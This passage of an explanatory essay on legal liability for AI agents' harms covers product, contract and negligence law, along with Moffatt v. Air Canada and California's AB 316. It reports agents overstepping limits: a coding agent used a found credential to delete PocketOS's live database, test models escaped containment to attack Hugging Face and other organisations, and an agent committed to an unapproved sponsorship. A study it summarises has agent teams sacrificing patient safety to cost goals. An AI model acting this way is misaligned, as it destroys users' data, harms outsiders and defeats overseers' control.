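- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it may be enough for the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

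A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a lot for AI models, whose makers often can't predict a particular failure. But a maker would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered that an agent sometimes copies the wrong number.

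The Directive wouldn't help the theatre even in Europe, because only human beings can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work. A homeowner whose agent deleted the family photographs could claim, unless a free backup restored them. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims about AI but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's law still governs negligence.

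### Contract terms

The theatre's simplest claim is under its contract with the firm. If the firm promised to pay the builder, the theatre has to prove only the promise, the failure to keep it and the loss. It doesn't matter whether Mara, the agent or nobody in particular was at fault. But if the firm promised only to take reasonable care, the theatre has to prove negligence, and the contract may limit what it can recover.

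The firm would then want the supplier to reimburse it. Suppose the firm pays $200 a month for the agent, and the supplier's terms limit its liability to the last twelve months' fees. The firm can recover at most $2,400 of its $48,000. To get that, it has to show that the supplier broke a promise, and the terms may make customers responsible for checking what the agent does. The law sometimes overrides such terms. In England, for example, a business that deals on its own standard terms can generally limit its liability only as far as is reasonable.

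The supplier's terms don't bind the theatre, which never agreed to them. But the terms might include an indemnity, the firm's promise to cover claims that others bring against the supplier. If the theatre won a claim against the supplier, the firm would still have to pay.

| Route | Whom the theatre sues | What it must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The firm | A careless employee, acting within the scope of the job | Perhaps no human was careless |
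| Negligence | The firm | A duty, too little care, and a loss that resulted | Showing that a better check would have worked |
| Product liability | The supplier | A defective product that caused damage of a kind the law covers | The loss is only money |
| Contract | The firm | A promise, its breach and the loss | The terms may limit the amount |

### "It was the AI"

The agent cannot take the blame in the firm's place under any of these routes. Companies have argued otherwise, with little success.

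In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website said they couldn't claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

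The tribunal found Air Canada itself negligent, so it didn't have to decide whether a company can be vicariously liable for a chatbot. Its decisions also don't bind other courts. The case is well known mainly because the airline's argument was so bold.

A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The tribunal in *Moffatt* had asked whether the airline took care over its website. The German court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, which makes it harder for a company to escape liability for false ones by pointing to careful engineering.

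California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The statute removes an excuse but doesn't create a new kind of claim, so if the theatre sued in California, it would still need one of the four routes. The firm could still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the error, or that the supplier was more to blame.

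### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting some storage, using a credential it had found in an unrelated file. The storage held both the live data and the backups. PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old, and the next morning people came to collect rental cars but the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

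Four businesses had some control over what the agent could do:

- PocketOS had left the credential where the agent could find it, and had no recent backup elsewhere.
- Cursor advertised protections against destructive commands, but relied at least partly on written instructions to the model.
- Anthropic had trained the model, which didn't follow those instructions.
- Railway, which hosted the database, carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program that sent the same command directly got no such delay.

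PocketOS and Railway disagreed about the credential. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, and wrote that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers could choose narrower credentials, but admitted that the process didn't make this choice obvious. The disagreement matters because a court can reduce what claimants recover if they were partly to blame.

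Railway's system treated the agent's command as PocketOS's own because the credential was valid, and it did what it would have done for Crane. Treating the agent and PocketOS as one party is sensible when deciding whether to obey a command. It doesn't settle who should bear the loss, since Railway could have obeyed the command and still kept the data for 48 hours.

Railway recovered the data within days and extended the 48-hour delay to commands that programs send. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented. Crane had contacted lawyers, but none of these accounts mentions a payment or a court ruling.

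If the data had stayed lost, the rental companies could have claimed against PocketOS under their contracts, and PocketOS would have had to try to recover its losses under its own contracts with Railway and Cursor. The new European directive wouldn't have helped any of them, because they are businesses and the data were used for work.

Afterwards, the agent wrote an explanation listing the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since models' accounts of their own reasons can be wrong. But it suggests that the rule was in the agent's instructions, which weakens the argument that a written rule was enough supervision.

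### The test models that broke into other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

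OpenAI built the models and set the test. It was also responsible for containing the models, while Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. No separate user was involved, so OpenAI could not blame one, as it might if a customer's agent went wrong. The only question about parties was whether the agents' acts were OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2026), the law was unclear about whether the agents were an extension of the company.

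An employer would have trouble calling this a frolic. Employees who broke into another business to steal the answers to their company's hacking exam would be breaking the exam's rules, but they would still be trying to pass it. The agents were likewise looking for answers to the task OpenAI had set them.

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. According to Bot Mutiny, the suit also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the nonprofit wants a court order to prevent a repeat. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

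AB 316 may not be enough to win the case, because of the word "knowingly". OpenAI can't argue that the agents acted autonomously, but it can argue that it didn't know what they were doing. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI did know, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Jackson and Ford report that a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. Knowing this is very different from knowing that agents would attack another company, but it would help to show negligence, which requires only that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

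Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Instead of suing, he asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Even if OpenAI agreed, that would not establish how much the law required it to pay.

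After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in September.

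In the first three incidents, Anthropic shared the controls with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither company knew it was open. The tests also ran without the monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public models. Anthropic says this monitoring would have blocked the behaviour.

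That would help an organisation suing for negligence, because Anthropic already had a precaution that it believes would have worked. Anthropic could answer that it can't measure a model's hacking ability while blocking the model from hacking. This is a fair reason to switch off the monitoring, but doing so makes it more important to check that the internet connection is off too.

Xinhua reports that Anthropic took full responsibility. CyberScoop quotes slightly narrower wording, in which Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A company can say this and still ask its partner to share the cost of a claim. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm, so any claim might be for little more than the cost of investigating. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also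 warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### Acts that nobody foresaw

The hardest cases arise when everyone was reasonably careful and the agent did something strange. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), has warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

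One proposal is to make the principal strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Mara's firm chose to use the agent and saves money by doing so, so it should pay when the agent loses the theatre's money. The theatre wouldn't have to find out how the agent works, and the firm could buy insurance. The usual objections are that this is unfair to a firm that did everything it reasonably could, and that it puts the cost on someone who can't retrain the model. But the theatre did nothing wrong either, and it had even less control over the agent than the firm did.

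Others prefer a standard of reasonable care. Stanciuc describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they hadn't reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. Under a rule like this, companies know they can avoid liability by taking sensible precautions. But the victim bears the loss when sensible precautions fail. The victim also has to find out what precautions the developer took, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would instead hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

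The economic argument for making suppliers pay is that they can often prevent accidents most cheaply. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff developed this approach to strict liability in a 1972 article, which asked who was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and then act on that comparison. Suppose a supplier could add a reliable check on account numbers for $200,000, while its 10,000 business customers would spend $500 each, or $5 million in total, to build their own.

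But the supplier isn't always the cheapest avoider. Only Mara's firm can phone the builder, for instance. At PocketOS, the cheapest avoider was arguably Railway, which already had a 48-hour delay and needed only to apply it to one more kind of command. If the law always made the AI supplier pay, companies like Railway would have less reason to fix such problems. A court could look for the cheapest avoider in each case, but then nobody would know in advance who needed insurance.

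Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes borrowing from the rules for people who act together. Under American law, someone who pursues a common plan with another person, or knowingly gives substantial help to that person's wrongdoing, can be liable for the resulting harm. Yao would examine the log of what the user and the agent did, find where the agent departed from the user's plan, and ask who should have prevented the departure. Yao doesn't claim that an AI agent is a partner in the legal sense, and never proposes making the agent pay.

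A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a human give the agent a goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harm?
- Did the agent have permission for this kind of step?
- Was the step risky, for example because it was irreversible or affected an outsider, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares an agent that chooses a bad way of pursuing the user's goal to an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work. People who hire contractors usually aren't liable for the contractor's methods, so liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that failed to require confirmation. Yao calls it a frolic when the agent abandons the user's goal for another. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

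Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he never approved it. Yao would look first at whoever let the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Whether such an agreement binds the user is a separate question about authority.

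Similar reasoning applies to the theatre's payment. Mara gave the agent a goal, the payment was a step towards it, and the agent had permission to send money. But the payment was hard to reverse and the agent didn't ask anyone to confirm the account. Yao's approach would assign responsibility to whoever left out the confirmation, which could be the supplier or Mara's firm, since the firm deployed the agent.

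This is a helpful way to organise the evidence, but the comparison with contractors is weak. It's acceptable to excuse a contractor's customer partly because the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue the agent, and the firm can stop it or change its instructions at any time, as it could with an employee. The comparison could also reward vague instructions, because a user who leaves more to the agent controls less of what it does. Yao partly answers this by arguing that users who knowingly grant sweeping authority should bear some of the blame.

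The comparison with a frolic has a similar problem. An employee on a frolic serves a purpose of their own and remains personally liable, but an agent that drifts from its task may not be serving anyone's purpose.

Yao's proposal also depends heavily on the log, which the defendant usually controls. It would therefore count a missing or selective log against whoever was responsible for keeping it. That seems right, and courts could adopt this rule without accepting the rest of the proposal.

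### Everyone's job and no one's

Large organisations divide work so finely that an error can get past many people without being any one person's fault. At Mara's firm, the IT department chose the agent, the finance director decided how many payments to check, Mara gave the instruction, and the supplier updated the model last month. Each could reasonably have thought that someone else was making sure the money went to the right account. The theatre can still sue the firm, but that does not make anyone there check where the payments go.

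People are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others are present, an example of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A firm that replaces one agent with a team of agents may have the same problem with its software.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models. In the two programming tasks, a team had a project manager that divided up the work and eight coders that each wrote one part.

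In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 or more per patient. The researchers deliberately made the goals incompatible to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

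Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, which meant missing roughly 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views and include almost no misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false. This time, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. A firm therefore can't assume that a model's teams will behave well on one job because they behaved well on another.

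Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' records from the sepsis task. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did. Agents often stayed within their own part of the job. Firms usually want this, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work whenever it disagrees can also be dangerous.

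The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points, after adjusting for the model. The last column shows how much of that estimated gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

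| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The project manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file, whoever had written it. On average, this made up for the disadvantage of working in a team, although the results were uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The document seems instead to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the job. On the news task, neither measure was reliable alone, but together they brought most models' teams close to the single agent.

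Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Neither did having the agents review each other's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Adding more reviewers may therefore not make a firm's payments safer.

In a third set of tests, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Without the lead, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most other models.

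All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. The tasks are also somewhat artificial because the goals are incompatible. The statistics can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, and they explained it less well on the news task. But appointing a safety lead is easy to try, and it makes sense for human organisations too.

Mara's firm might have one agent reading invoices, a second matching them to orders, a third entering bank details and a fourth sending the money. The firm could tell one of them to make sure each payment reaches the right account, and let it stop any that looks wrong. It should also name a person with the same power, because an agent can't be sued, sacked or embarrassed. The firm's lawyers might worry that naming someone would help the theatre prove carelessness. But the firm will probably have to repay the theatre anyway, and a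 named person might notice the wrong account number before the money leaves.
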